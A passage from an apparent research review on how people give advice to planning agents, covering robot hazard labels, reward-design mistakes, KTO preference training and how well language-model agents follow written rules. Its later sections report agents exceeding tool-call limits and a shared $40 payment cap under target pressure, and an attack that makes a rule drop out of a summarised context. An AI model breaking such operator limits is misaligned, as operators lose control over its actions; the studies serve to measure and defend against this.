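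Both alternatives that involve an operator's corrections could also have been stronger. With plan revision, each rejection removed only one state, so ruling out one hole could take several rejections. An operator who could reject a route by drawing a shape might have needed little more time than one who drew labels. With action pruning, the robot asked for a check before its actions, which led to 98 checks in the corridor and 123 in the hole, at 3.5 to 4 seconds per check. Asking only about dangerous actions would have taken much less time.

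The trial was also small. The number of repetitions of each experiment is given as 20 in the text but 12 in the table of results. Vanhée and colleagues don't give the number of operators or how much the results varied. The two planners in the corridor had the same task with no labels to consider, yet their times differ by 0.8 seconds, so differences of that size are probably due to chance. The gap between 8.1 and 27.2 seconds is much larger and unlikely to be chance.

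Other people may not get the same results in other places. The operators were experimenters with at least ten minutes of training in driving and advising the robot. They faced one kind of hazard, which they marked in red, so the times don't cover the harder decision between red and orange. The planner assumed that every move would succeed. Vanhée and colleagues drew some of their criteria from work on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire on perceived workload, but report no scores from it or any other measure of usability. They write that their industrial partners tested the system and were highly satisfied with its flexibility and the reduced mental strain, but give no data to support this.

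### Operator time over repeated missions

Labels stay on the map, so their advantage should grow with use. The next table extends the times from the hole mission to repeated missions past the same hole. The rows with a route check add 1.7 seconds per mission, the time from the corridor.

| Arrangement | 1 mission | 10 missions | 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, no route check | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
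| Labels, with a route check each time | 10 s | 25 s | 178 s |
| Teleoperation | 27 s | 272 s | 2,720 s |
| Plan revision, starting afresh each time | 35 s | 349 s | 3,490 s |
| Plan revision that keeps old corrections | 35 s | 50 s | 203 s |
| Action pruning, same route every time | 473 s | 473 s | 473 s |

After 100 missions, labels with a route check have saved the operator over 40 minutes compared with teleoperation. A plan-revision system that stored its corrections would do almost as well, so in the long run most of the saving comes from storing the operator's advice, and much less from drawing it on a map in advance. Action pruning's total operator time falls below teleoperation's on the eighteenth mission, provided the route never changes. In the trial, the robot had to train again just to drive back to its starting point.

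These totals assume that nothing in the building changes. If someone fills in the hole but leaves the red mark on the map, the robot keeps making a detour. In the three-corridor example, a planner that chose corridor C because of the puddle in A would still choose C after the puddle dried, wasting six moves on every mission. The operator may never notice, because the robot still reaches its goal.

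A new hazard without a label is more serious. Suppose that on each mission there is a 1% chance that an unlabelled hazard has appeared on the robot's route. Over 100 missions, the robot has a 63% chance of running into at least one. If the operator looks over the area for five seconds before each mission and spots nine out of ten new hazards, the chance falls to about 10%. Operator time rises from 8 to 508 seconds, still 37 minutes less than teleoperation. The operator can catch a hazard only if it is visible in the video or on the map, or if someone on site reports it. The trial's operator time covers only driving, checking and advising, not looking for new hazards.

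### Marking areas in a home

*Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) studies how owners of a vacuum-cleaning robot can tell it to stay off a carpet or out of a bedroom. The user specifies a line or a closed shape, then a point on the side that the robot should avoid. The program extends an open line to the walls, so a short line across a doorway closes off a whole room. It then marks the area as occupied on the robot's map. The path planner treats this area like a wall, so no goal can override the label. This makes it stricter than the Caen robot's red areas.

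In the first experiment, 15 people with little knowledge of robotics marked the border of a 2 by 1.25 metre carpet in three ways. They led the robot round the edge by showing it visual markers, led it with a laser pointer, or walked round with a tablet and selected points on the floor. The tablet's augmented-reality display drew the border over the live camera picture. In the second experiment, one practised user marked ten borders between 4 and 13 metres long, five times with each method.

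| Method | Time, 15 beginners | Overlap | Time, practised user | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual markers | 129 s | 65.5% | 85 s | 86.6% |
| Laser pointer | 112 s | 66.4% | 79 s | 84.6% |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 40 s | 68.5% | 27 s | 85.3% |

The tablet was about three times as fast because the user didn't have to wait for the robot. With all three methods, longer borders took more time, as *This Far, No Further* (2017) had already found for the laser pointer. For a 13-metre border, the practised user needed 50 seconds with the tablet and about two and a half minutes with either of the other methods.

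Overlap is the area that the drawn and correct shapes share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. An overlap of 68.5% could mean that the border is 16 centimetres too wide all the way round, which is harmless, or that a shape of the right size is 37 centimetres too far to one side, which leaves a strip of carpet unprotected. The difference hardly matters for a carpet, but an uncovered strip of acid could destroy the robot, so a measure for danger labels should count the uncovered area separately.

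The Caen operators needed only 8.1 seconds to mark a hole, but they drew on the map. Sprute and colleagues consider this unsuitable for accurate borders because it is hard to match points on a robot's map to points in a featureless room. Vanhée and colleagues didn't measure how well the red marks covered the hole. An error of 37 centimetres would be nearly two tiles on their grid. Operators who draw on a map could leave a generous margin, but the robot would then take longer detours. Marking points on the floor with a tablet requires the user to be in the room, whereas the Caen robot is meant partly for places too dangerous for people.

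Later work by the same group supports augmented reality but is more favorable to drawing on a map. In *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) added a graphical interface to the comparison. The 25 participants rated the augmented-reality tablet highest for intuitiveness, comfort, learnability and feedback. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace*, Sprute (2020) reports that augmented reality outperformed sketching on the robot's map, but the laser pointer was not significantly better than sketching.

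Advice by laser pointer was faster to give when cameras other than the robot's own could also see the spot. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, added three ceiling cameras, a display and voice commands, though a hidden person carried out the commands. Fifteen participants closed off a room, excluded a carpet and restricted the robot to a dirty corner. They worked 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as they did with only the robot's camera. Much of the time saved came from not having to lead the robot to the area first, so the difference would be smaller if the robot started nearby.

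Participants completed 91.1% of the runs correctly with either version. They had no trouble with the border, and every failure involved the point that indicates which side to avoid. Some were unsure where to put it, particularly when the robot was supposed to stay inside the marked corner and avoid the rest of the room. Putting the point on the wrong side reverses the advice, but the overlap figures don't reflect these mistakes because Sprute and colleagues counted them separately from accuracy. Users of the Caen interface choose the type of advice before drawing, so the equivalent mistake would probably be choosing the wrong colour. Vanhée and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

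These studies tested only complete bans, though Sprute and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an occupancy of 75% could mark an area that the robot should avoid unless it has to enter. That is close to the Caen robot's softer labels, but the planner would again need a rule for how long a detour to take to avoid such an area.

All these methods take longer as the border grows, because the user has to trace it. Sprute's thesis describes a system that learns from the borders people have drawn and recommends new ones, using cameras that recognise what is in the room. This reduced the time and made it constant for borders of any length. A similar approach might also help a Caen operator, who has to mark the second puddle of acid down the corridor separately. The robot could suggest the label for the operator to confirm, provided its cameras could recognise the puddle.

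### When the robot should ask

An operator with other work to do can't watch the map all the time, so some systems have the robot ask for help. Two studies from 2026, both led by Yanran Jiang at the Australian research agency CSIRO, examine when people step in without being asked and when a robot should ask for help. In both, people helped by placing waypoints, which specify where the robot should go next but not what it should avoid.

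In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could step in once per tunnel, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much the robot explored. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often before the robot had time to free itself. Their help made no significant difference compared with no intervention, whereas more experienced people improved the robot's results. Novices were about as confident as experts, although eight participants didn't provide ratings and only five of the 27 were experts. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

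Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. The researchers describe this preference as stronger among novices, but the effect of expertise was not statistically significant.

The other study, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), tested such requests on a real robot. Its program learned from records of 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. The program tends to ask for help when it predicts little progress alone and a lot with help. Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had found. In one session the robot never asked for help, in another it followed fixed rules, such as asking after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, and in the third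 it used the trained program.

| | No requests | Fixed rules | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The trained program interrupted people less often, and the robot explored more. The robot took an average of 11 seconds to resume after a request, compared with 14 under the fixed rules, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants' trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the sessions either.

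Workload was highest when the robot never asked, even though nobody interrupted the participants. They had to keep checking the robot themselves, and several found it hard to divide their attention between that and the photographs. The Caen trial's operator time leaves out this checking, so it understates the effort of an operator who draws a label in 8.1 seconds but then keeps checking the robot for the rest of the mission.

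A robot that takes labels would need different reasons to ask for help. In the program that Jiang and colleagues trained, the value of help depends on how much the robot explores afterwards. A label can also help on later missions, so a question about a puddle might be worth an interruption even if the answer slows the robot down on the current one. A request triggered by poor progress also comes too late for many hazards. The robot that fell into the hole was following its planned route, and a robot approaching unmarked acid may make good progress until it gets there. To ask in time, it would have to recognise that it doesn't know what is in front of it. Vanhée and colleagues point out that systems that decide when to ask must judge whether a question is worthwhile, which can be difficult. They were nevertheless working on combining the Advice-MDP with a planning model that treats people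 as sources of observations, so that the operator could give labels in advance and the robot could ask about anything the operator had missed.

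## How the choice of advice types affects errors and results

Whether advice is right depends partly on the types of advice a person can give. Someone who can only praise or blame an agent will make different mistakes from someone who has to supply numbers or pick a colour. Operator time does not measure these mistakes. Researchers have studied people using several sets of advice types, but usually only one per study.

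### Plain-language advice to drones

Of these studies, the drone study that separates control advice from declarative advice put the fewest limits on what people could say. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, gave six surveillance tasks to 24 people, over half of whom had a qualification in computer science. In each task, a planner had already produced a plan for several drones to photograph vessels, visit friendly assets and sometimes deliver pallets. Participants then read an intelligence update containing something missing from the planner's model, such as fog over two cells. They wrote their own plan, and then wrote in ordinary language what they would tell the planner to make it produce that plan.

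The researchers translated this advice into temporal logic by hand, which took about 30 minutes for six tasks, and ran the planner again. They scored every plan on a separate model, giving 20 points for each goal or preference met and 10 for each ordering respected, and subtracting 1 for each action.

| Task | Planner without advice | Person's own plan | Planner with advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
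| 1. Fog | 72 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 83 |
| 2. One friendly target, one armed and hostile | 65 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 87 |
| 3. Headwind for one drone | 76 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 92 |
| 4. One drone out of service, one friendly target | 63 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 68 |
| 5. Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 70 |
| 6. Uncertain location of a pallet | 70 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 80 |

Advice raised the expected score by 10.2% on average. It improved the plan in 135 of 144 cases and made it worse in one, where the participant had misunderstood the update. But the planner without advice had no information about the fog or the missiles, so the gain mostly measures how useful that information was. Marking two foggy cells in red might have worked as well as writing a sentence, but the study didn't test this.

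In the fog task, the planner improved on the participants' own plans. Many participants had sent a drone to photograph the target from one side of the fog and then fly three cells to an asset. Most of their written advice only ruled out taking the photo in certain cells, so the planner could have the drone take it on the other side, one cell from the asset.

In task 2, the planner did worse with the participants' advice than the participants had done by hand, because the advice didn't control the drones as they intended. Participants never saw the resulting plans, and Singh and colleagues believe they would have corrected their advice if they had. Those corrections would probably have recovered only part of the loss. The advised plans fell 16.3 points short of the best possible score, but the participants' own plans already fell 13.2 points short, so only about 3 points were lost between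 what participants intended and how the planner applied their advice.

Participants gave 112 pieces of declarative advice and 32 of control advice, and used more declarative advice in later tasks. The researchers conclude that declarative advice leads to plans less like the ones people expect, which could reduce trust. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The planner's version lacked an average of 5.5 actions from the participant's own plan in the first three tasks and 6.5 in the last three. But the later tasks also posed different problems, and a direct comparison of the two types of advice found no significant difference.

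The translation also changed how binding the advice was. One participant wanted to turn a drone off so that another would do all the work. The researchers encoded this as three preferences (stay in one cell, don't photograph the first target, don't photograph the second), and the planner could break any of them if that produced a better plan. Soft advice also slowed planning, because it adds conditions without ruling out any plans. Planning took 55 seconds on average with advice and 0.6 seconds without.

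### Rewards written by experts

Numbers give people more control over trade-offs, but even specialists often choose the wrong ones. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

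The experts' rewards made the intended behaviour optimal in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when the two were as far apart as possible. In the second layout, 53% of the experts had therefore failed to express the task.

One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. To simplify, suppose thirst returns exactly ten steps after the last drink. If the food is three steps from the water, a round trip earns 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 8.35 in 13 steps. Staying at the water and drinking earns 6.5 in that time, so the agent does better by going to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the round trip earns 5.05 in 19 steps and staying earns 9.5, so the best policy is never to eat. The same participant had explained during the session that a positive reward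 for being hungry but not thirsty could cause this behavior.

Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

Labels would not necessarily have helped this agent, even though people were already sorting states from best to worst. Suppose someone marks "hungry and thirsty" as forbidden and "neither" as desired. A planner that first minimises visits to forbidden states will also keep the agent beside the water, because the agent may become thirsty on any trip to the food.

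Experts usually choose reward values by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process. This method can lead people to discard better rewards. Of the 22 people in the experiment who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

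### Critique and action advice

People can also steer a learning agent by judging what it has just done (critique) or by telling it what to do next (action advice). In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening (2018) describe an experiment in which 24 people with little or no experience of machine learning trained one agent of each kind by voice. Each agent had to carry an injured person out of a grid while avoiding radiation, and both used the same underlying learning algorithm. People could praise or blame the critique agent in any words, which a program sorted into positive and negative. The action advice agent accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right".

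In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), participants rated the action-advice agent as less frustrating, more intelligent and easier to understand than the critique agent. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. One participant felt powerless to stop the critique agent from jumping into a radioactive pit. Another wanted to give it more complex advice than praise and blame.

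The two agents differed in more than vocabulary, though. The action-advice agent always obeyed and kept going in the same direction for several steps, whereas critique only influenced the other agent's choices. In a second experiment, Feigh and Krening had 24 people train four agents with the same four words. One agent followed each instruction for one step, one followed it for five steps, one obeyed only with some probability over five steps, and one waited two seconds before starting. People found the agent that always obeyed for five steps the least frustrating and the delayed one the most. Since the vocabulary was the same for all four, some of the advantage of action advice in the first experiment may have come from how promptly the agent obeyed. Someone drawing labels on a map probably minds a delay less than someone calling out directions.

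Other comparisons had similar results. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people who suggested an agent's next action were more accurate than people who evaluated its last one, gave more advice per attempt and were willing to help for longer. Advice also worked better than feedback in most of the experiments with real users in Kircher's master's thesis.

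It is less clear what this means for labels on a map. In the radiation game, people could see the whole grid and usually knew the best route. An operator who knows that a puddle contains acid may not know which way the robot should go, and then cannot give action advice.

People also seem to use rewards to communicate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible or to treat each reward as a comment on the action it has just taken. People's feedback fitted the second idea better in two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019), by the same researchers, argues the point at more length.

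This problem affects any planner that adds up human feedback. A teacher who praises each step towards the door means that the step was correct, but a learner that adds up praise can step back and repeat the step to earn more, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Similarly, an operator who marks two cells as desired may mean only that the ground there is safe, and may not have considered how a planner would count visits.

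### Mistakes with labels

Operators who use labels don't have to choose numbers, but they can still pick the wrong label, forget one, use too many, contradict themselves or leave old labels on the map. The next table goes through examples of these mistakes in the three corridors, where A contains the puddle, B the loose sand and C firm ground.

The weighted sum again gives 20 for the goal, −1 per move, −10 for a forbidden cell, −1 for an undesired one and +1 for a desired one. The ranked planner prioritizes reaching the goal, then entering as few forbidden cells as possible, then maximizing the number of desired cells minus undesired ones.

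| Mistake | Weighted sum | Ranked order | Either planner, if C closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | B |
| Puddle marked undesired | A | C | A |
| Sand marked forbidden | C | C | A |
| Puddle not marked | A | C | A |
| One extra forbidden cell in B and one in C | A | C | A |
| Desired cells in C also marked undesired | B | C | B |
| Puddle has dried up, label still there | C | C | B |

When all three corridors are open, the ranked planner takes corridor C regardless of the mistake. When C is closed, four of the six mistakes cause the robot to go through the puddle.

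**Wrong hardness** can cause errors whether the advice is too soft or too hard. If the puddle is marked undesired, the planner ranks it above three cells of sand. If the sand is marked forbidden as a precaution, B has three forbidden cells and A has one, so the robot goes through the acid to avoid the sand. If the planner treated forbidden cells as walls, it would find no route once C closed, and the operator would at least notice. When advice is too soft, as with the drone that a participant wanted to turn off, the planner may ignore it without any sign of a problem.

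Labels are often missing because the operator doesn't know something about the robot. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, give the example of someone who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail and not knowing it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire. Nobody had marked the lamps as something to keep dry, because that would be unnecessary with a pail.

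Sikes and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch by counting the facts that are true in only one of two final states, the one the person expected and the one the robot reached. If the person expected "plants watered, lamps intact" and got "plants watered, fire", the difference is two. Usually nobody knows exactly which plan the person has in mind, so the method uses a model of what the person believes about the robot to calculate the minimum and maximum possible differences. It then looks for the smallest change to the surroundings, such as removing the hose, that brings both below a limit. The maximum can greatly overstate the likely mismatch, because it includes plans that no person would expect.

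If the robot reached the goal undamaged, comparing final states would also not show that it had gone through the puddle. Sikes and colleagues point out that a designer can add facts to the state that record where the robot has been, but this requires someone to think of recording puddles.

How people give their input may also affect what they leave out. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) studied language models that build websites, and compared people's written feedback with critiques inferred from how people used the sites. With one of the models, the inferred critiques led to 365 added lines of code, compared with 188 for the written feedback. The two kinds of input also covered different problems. Search and its results accounted for 26% of the inferred critiques, while written feedback focused on filters and sorting (25%) and the shopping cart and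 checkout (20%). Building websites is very different from planning routes, and more code isn't necessarily better, but an operator who occasionally drives a robot through a building might likewise reveal hazards they would not have thought to mark.

**Over-marking** makes labels less informative. If every corridor has a forbidden cell, that label no longer distinguishes the routes. The weighted-sum planner then relies mostly on length and picks A. The ranked planner relies on the desired and undesired labels, which work only while C is open. If forbidden cells are treated as walls, the robot has no route and stays where it is. This may annoy an operator, but it is easier to diagnose than a robot driving through acid on an over-marked map.

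The planner resolves **contradictory labels** by whichever rule the designer chose. In a weighted sum, a desired and an undesired label on the same cell cancel, so the planner treats the cell as if nobody had marked it. In the table's example, this is enough to send the robot across the sand. Krening's agent keeps only the latest advice for each state. This lets a person correct a mistake by giving new advice, but on a shared map it would also let one operator erase another's warning. The operator isn't notified of the conflict under any of these rules, though a notification would often be more useful than resolving it.

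Stale labels usually show up as an unexplained detour or, in the table, as an unnecessary trip across the sand. Advice can also go stale within seconds. Krening's agent repeats each instruction for a set number of steps and stores it for every new cell it passes through. In simulation, two instructions, "down" and then "right", were enough to guide it along the shortest route on its first attempt. But when a program gave advice at random moments, 20% of the time, the agent that repeated each instruction for five steps did worse than one that followed it for a single step, because it had stored instructions for cells next to walls and kept driving into the walls. Krening expects that a person watching would quickly correct this, but nobody would be watching the Caen robot that closely.

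### Whether named categories are safer than numbers

The main argument for using a few named categories is that people handle numbers badly. Booth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because their participants were specialists with only four numbers to choose. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that people who score an agent's behaviour usually give non-optimal numerical rewards. Numeric weights also confused users in the earlier work that Lee and colleagues drew on.

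Evidence that people find numbers difficult doesn't show that categories are safe. None of these studies gave some people labels and others numeric weights for the same task and planner, or compared a set of four labels with a set of two or six. The experiments on critique and action advice come closest to a direct comparison, but neither kind of advice uses labels on places. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier interface that let operators raise or lower the reward for an area of a map. It would be a natural alternative to compare with labels, but its designers ran no controlled experiment with people. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* did test people on grids, but it compared writing rewards for one environment at a time with writing them for all environments together, so every participant still wrote numbers.

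The claim also conflates whether labels reduce operators' mistakes with who should set the penalties. Operators probably make fewer mistakes when they label places "undesired" or "forbidden" than when they choose between −7 and −12. But a planner that adds up penalties still needs numbers, and if the operator doesn't choose them, the designer does. An operator who sets the numbers can at least see and change them.

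A small set of labels also forces people to simplify what they know. An operator who would accept a one-minute detour to avoid the sand, but not a ten-minute one, has no label for that preference. When the categories are ranked, this loss of detail does little harm as long as they are far apart in importance, as acid and sand are. It does more harm with places in between, where two careful operators could reasonably choose different colours and get very different routes.

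A fair test would give two groups the same map and facts about it, have one group use labels and the other use weights, and score the resulting routes after some corridors had closed. Scoring only the first route, before any closures, would miss most of the mistakes in the table.

### What a displayed plan can catch

Showing the operator the planned route before the robot moves lets the operator catch mistakes that affect that route. With the weighted sum in the table, the planned route goes through the unmarked puddle, so an operator who remembers the puddle will see the mistake at once. A display would also show when no route is left, and it would probably have exposed some of the misdirected advice in the second drone task.

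Showing an operator the chosen plan can't reveal a mistake that doesn't yet change that plan. The ranked planner displays corridor C in all seven rows, and an operator would rightly approve it each time. Booth and colleagues found the same problem with rewards. Their program placed the food and water at random for each training run and kept them there throughout, so an expert who saw the agent do well with both nearby couldn't tell that it would starve when they were further apart.

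Testing only the situations that look difficult can also miss errors. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* searched for environments that would help a simulated designer find errors in a self-driving car's reward. The environments it chose led to better rewards than random ones or ones that a rule of thumb rated as difficult. In one useful environment, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A planner that uses labels could apply this idea by also showing the route it would take if part of the current one closed. For the three corridors, showing "if C closes, A" would expose four of the six mistakes and take the operator only a few more seconds.

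A route drawn as a single line on a map also doesn't show what happens when a move fails. The route past five slippery cells looks the same whether the chance of sliding into the puddle is 0.1% or 9.6%, so the operator would also need to see the risk.

Finally, a person's approval of a plan is only as reliable as their idea of a good plan. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs, and warns that the score can mislead if those preferences don't reflect the person's true beliefs. An operator who thinks the acid is water will approve a route through it. People can also reject a good plan. In the fog task, the planner's route was better than the one most participants had written, so those participants would have rejected it if they had checked only whether it matched their own.

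## Labels and rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools such as a command line, a file system or an email account. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before it chooses its next action. A robot's operator can mark cells on a map because someone has already divided the map into cells, but a language-model agent has no such list of states. The closest equivalent to a state is the whole context plus every file, inbox and account the agent can reach, and the same combination rarely occurs twice.

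The operator therefore writes a sentence, such as "never email anyone outside the company", instead of colouring a cell. The model interprets that sentence along with everything else in the context, and no planner converts it into a weight, a rank or a limit. People can also apply labels earlier, by training the model on outputs they have marked as good or bad, or later, by having separate software check each tool call before it runs.

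### Desired and undesired outputs in training

In much of this training, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on those choices. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single outputs, each marked "desirable" or "undesirable". It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

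For an output y to a prompt x, the method first measures how much training has changed the model:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before this training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the outputs the model now produces, so it measures how far the model has moved overall. The value of a labelled output is

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desired

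v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesired

The function σ (sigma) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (beta) sets how quickly the value v levels off. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for desired outputs and λ_U for undesired ones. This makes desired outputs more likely and undesired outputs less likely, compared with how the model has changed in general.

Suppose training has made each word of a 100-word answer about 10% more likely, so r is about 10. With β at 0.1, z₀ at 0 and both weights at 1, the answer's value is 0.73 if it is desired and 0.27 if it is undesired. If training had shifted the model's outputs in general by the same amount, z₀ would also be 10 and both values would be 0.5. A change therefore increases the value only if it separates desired outputs from the rest.

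As with the weighted sum, someone has to choose the two weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desired examples be 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesired examples. With one desired example for every ten undesired ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 if λ_U is 1. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest making the product for undesired examples the larger one. No choice of weights turns "undesired" into "forbidden", because training only makes an output less likely.

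KTO matched or beat DPO at every model size tested, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. One model scored 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO did better than DPO even after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desired examples. In another test, they kept only one output per prompt, leaving no pairs. The KTO model then won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers and the DPO model won 60.0%, but each figure has a margin of almost 4 points, so the difference could be chance.

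KTO also gives little weight to examples whose labels conflict strongly with what the model has learned. When β(r − z₀) is 5, an example has about 1/38 of the effect it has at 0. This protects training from wrong labels, since a "desired" output that has become very unlikely under the model may be a labelling mistake. But it can also weaken correct labels, so marking a harmful output undesired has little effect if training has already made that output much more likely.

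*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) later adapted the objective for image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual. Training is a slow way for an operator to give advice, though. Someone who wants an agent to leave one folder alone this afternoon will put the request in the prompt rather than retrain the model.

### How often agents follow written instructions

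A single prompt can contain several kinds of label. "Fix the failing test, keep the functions short if you can, and never touch the database folder" has a goal, a soft preference and a prohibition. People who use coding agents often keep such instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two such agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, put the file's text into a message to the model. Claude Code adds a statement that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. The model still has to interpret and apply the prohibition, however firmly it is worded.

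*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared instruction files from 268 public code repositories with 6,541 changes that agents had made there. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against these changes, and average compliance was 59.8%. Agents followed many instructions every time and many others never, so the average isn't the chance that any one instruction will work. Compliance also differed by type of instruction and by agent. The study doesn't establish why compliance varied, so an operator can't yet tell in advance which instructions an agent will ignore.

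Tests with explicit limits on tool use gave worse results. In *CCTU* (2026), every model broke a constraint in more than half of the tasks, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so in 86.83%. Models broke the limit on the number of tool calls more often than any other resource limit. *CCTU* suggests this may be because training rewards models for finishing a task, however many attempts it takes. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.1 keep to limits on particular tools but made it exceed the overall limit more often. Both models have successors, so the rates may be out of date.

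*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that a coding agent tended to follow an instruction less as it wrote more code in a session. Varying the length of the configuration file between 25 and 500 lines made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a contradicting instruction in a second file. Shortening the file may therefore not improve compliance.

Prohibitions seem to lose force more than requirements over a long session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports this difference from 4,416 simulated trials. A goal is a requirement and a forbidden label is a prohibition, so their relative importance can shift during a session even if nobody edits the prompt. In the Advice-MDP, by contrast, a forbidden cell counts equally on every move.

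A prohibition can also disappear altogether. When the context becomes too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which may leave out a standing rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that must not email anyone outside the company. The assistant reliably refuses such requests while the rule is in the context, but carries them out once the summary has dropped it. The researchers measured the effect in seven model families with four ways of shortening the context, and showed that an attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads can make the loss of a rule more likely.

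Some of this may improve with training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It gives no figures for the improvement.

Better memory doesn't help when the instruction itself is out of date. A line in an instruction file such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it may only describe the code at the time it was written. If the programmers later switch to another method and the line stays in the file, an agent that follows it is like the robot that keeps avoiding a puddle that has dried up. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* attributes such mistakes partly to the model receiving the file as an instruction, but the current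 code only as tool output when the agent opens it.

### When a rule gets in the way of the goal

*EAIR* (2026) simulated a company in which agents handled five customer contacts over a quarter. The agents could approve payments of up to $20 themselves, but total payments for the quarter were not to exceed $40. They were also under mild or strong pressure to meet a service target. In 48 of 60 episodes, run with ten models, total payments exceeded the cap. In 47 of those 48, several agents had each made payments that were permitted individually but together broke the cap.

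Agents broke the cap in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. With so few episodes, the difference could be chance, and the researchers changed the wording, the dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so their effects can't be separated. Average payments were $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure, but success on the service target was 7.3% in both, so the extra spending evidently did not improve service. The high rate under mild pressure suggests that even a small conflict can lead agents to break a cap.

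An agent could exceed the cap because it loses track of the total, or because it understands the cap and breaks it to improve its results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for deliberate violations. It gives agents an ordinary performance target that conflicts with a constraint, with no attacker or instruction pushing them to break the constraint. Reminding an agent of the cap before each payment should help if it has forgotten, but not if it has decided that the target is more important.

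### Allow, ask and deny rules

An operator can have software check each tool call instead of relying on the model. Anthropic documents three types of rule for its agent Claude Code. An allow rule lets a tool call run without approval, an ask rule makes the program ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

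Suppose a user has these four rules, where Bash is the tool that runs commands and an asterisk stands for any text:

- deny `Bash(aws *)`
- ask `Bash(git push *)`
- allow `Bash(git *)`
- allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)`

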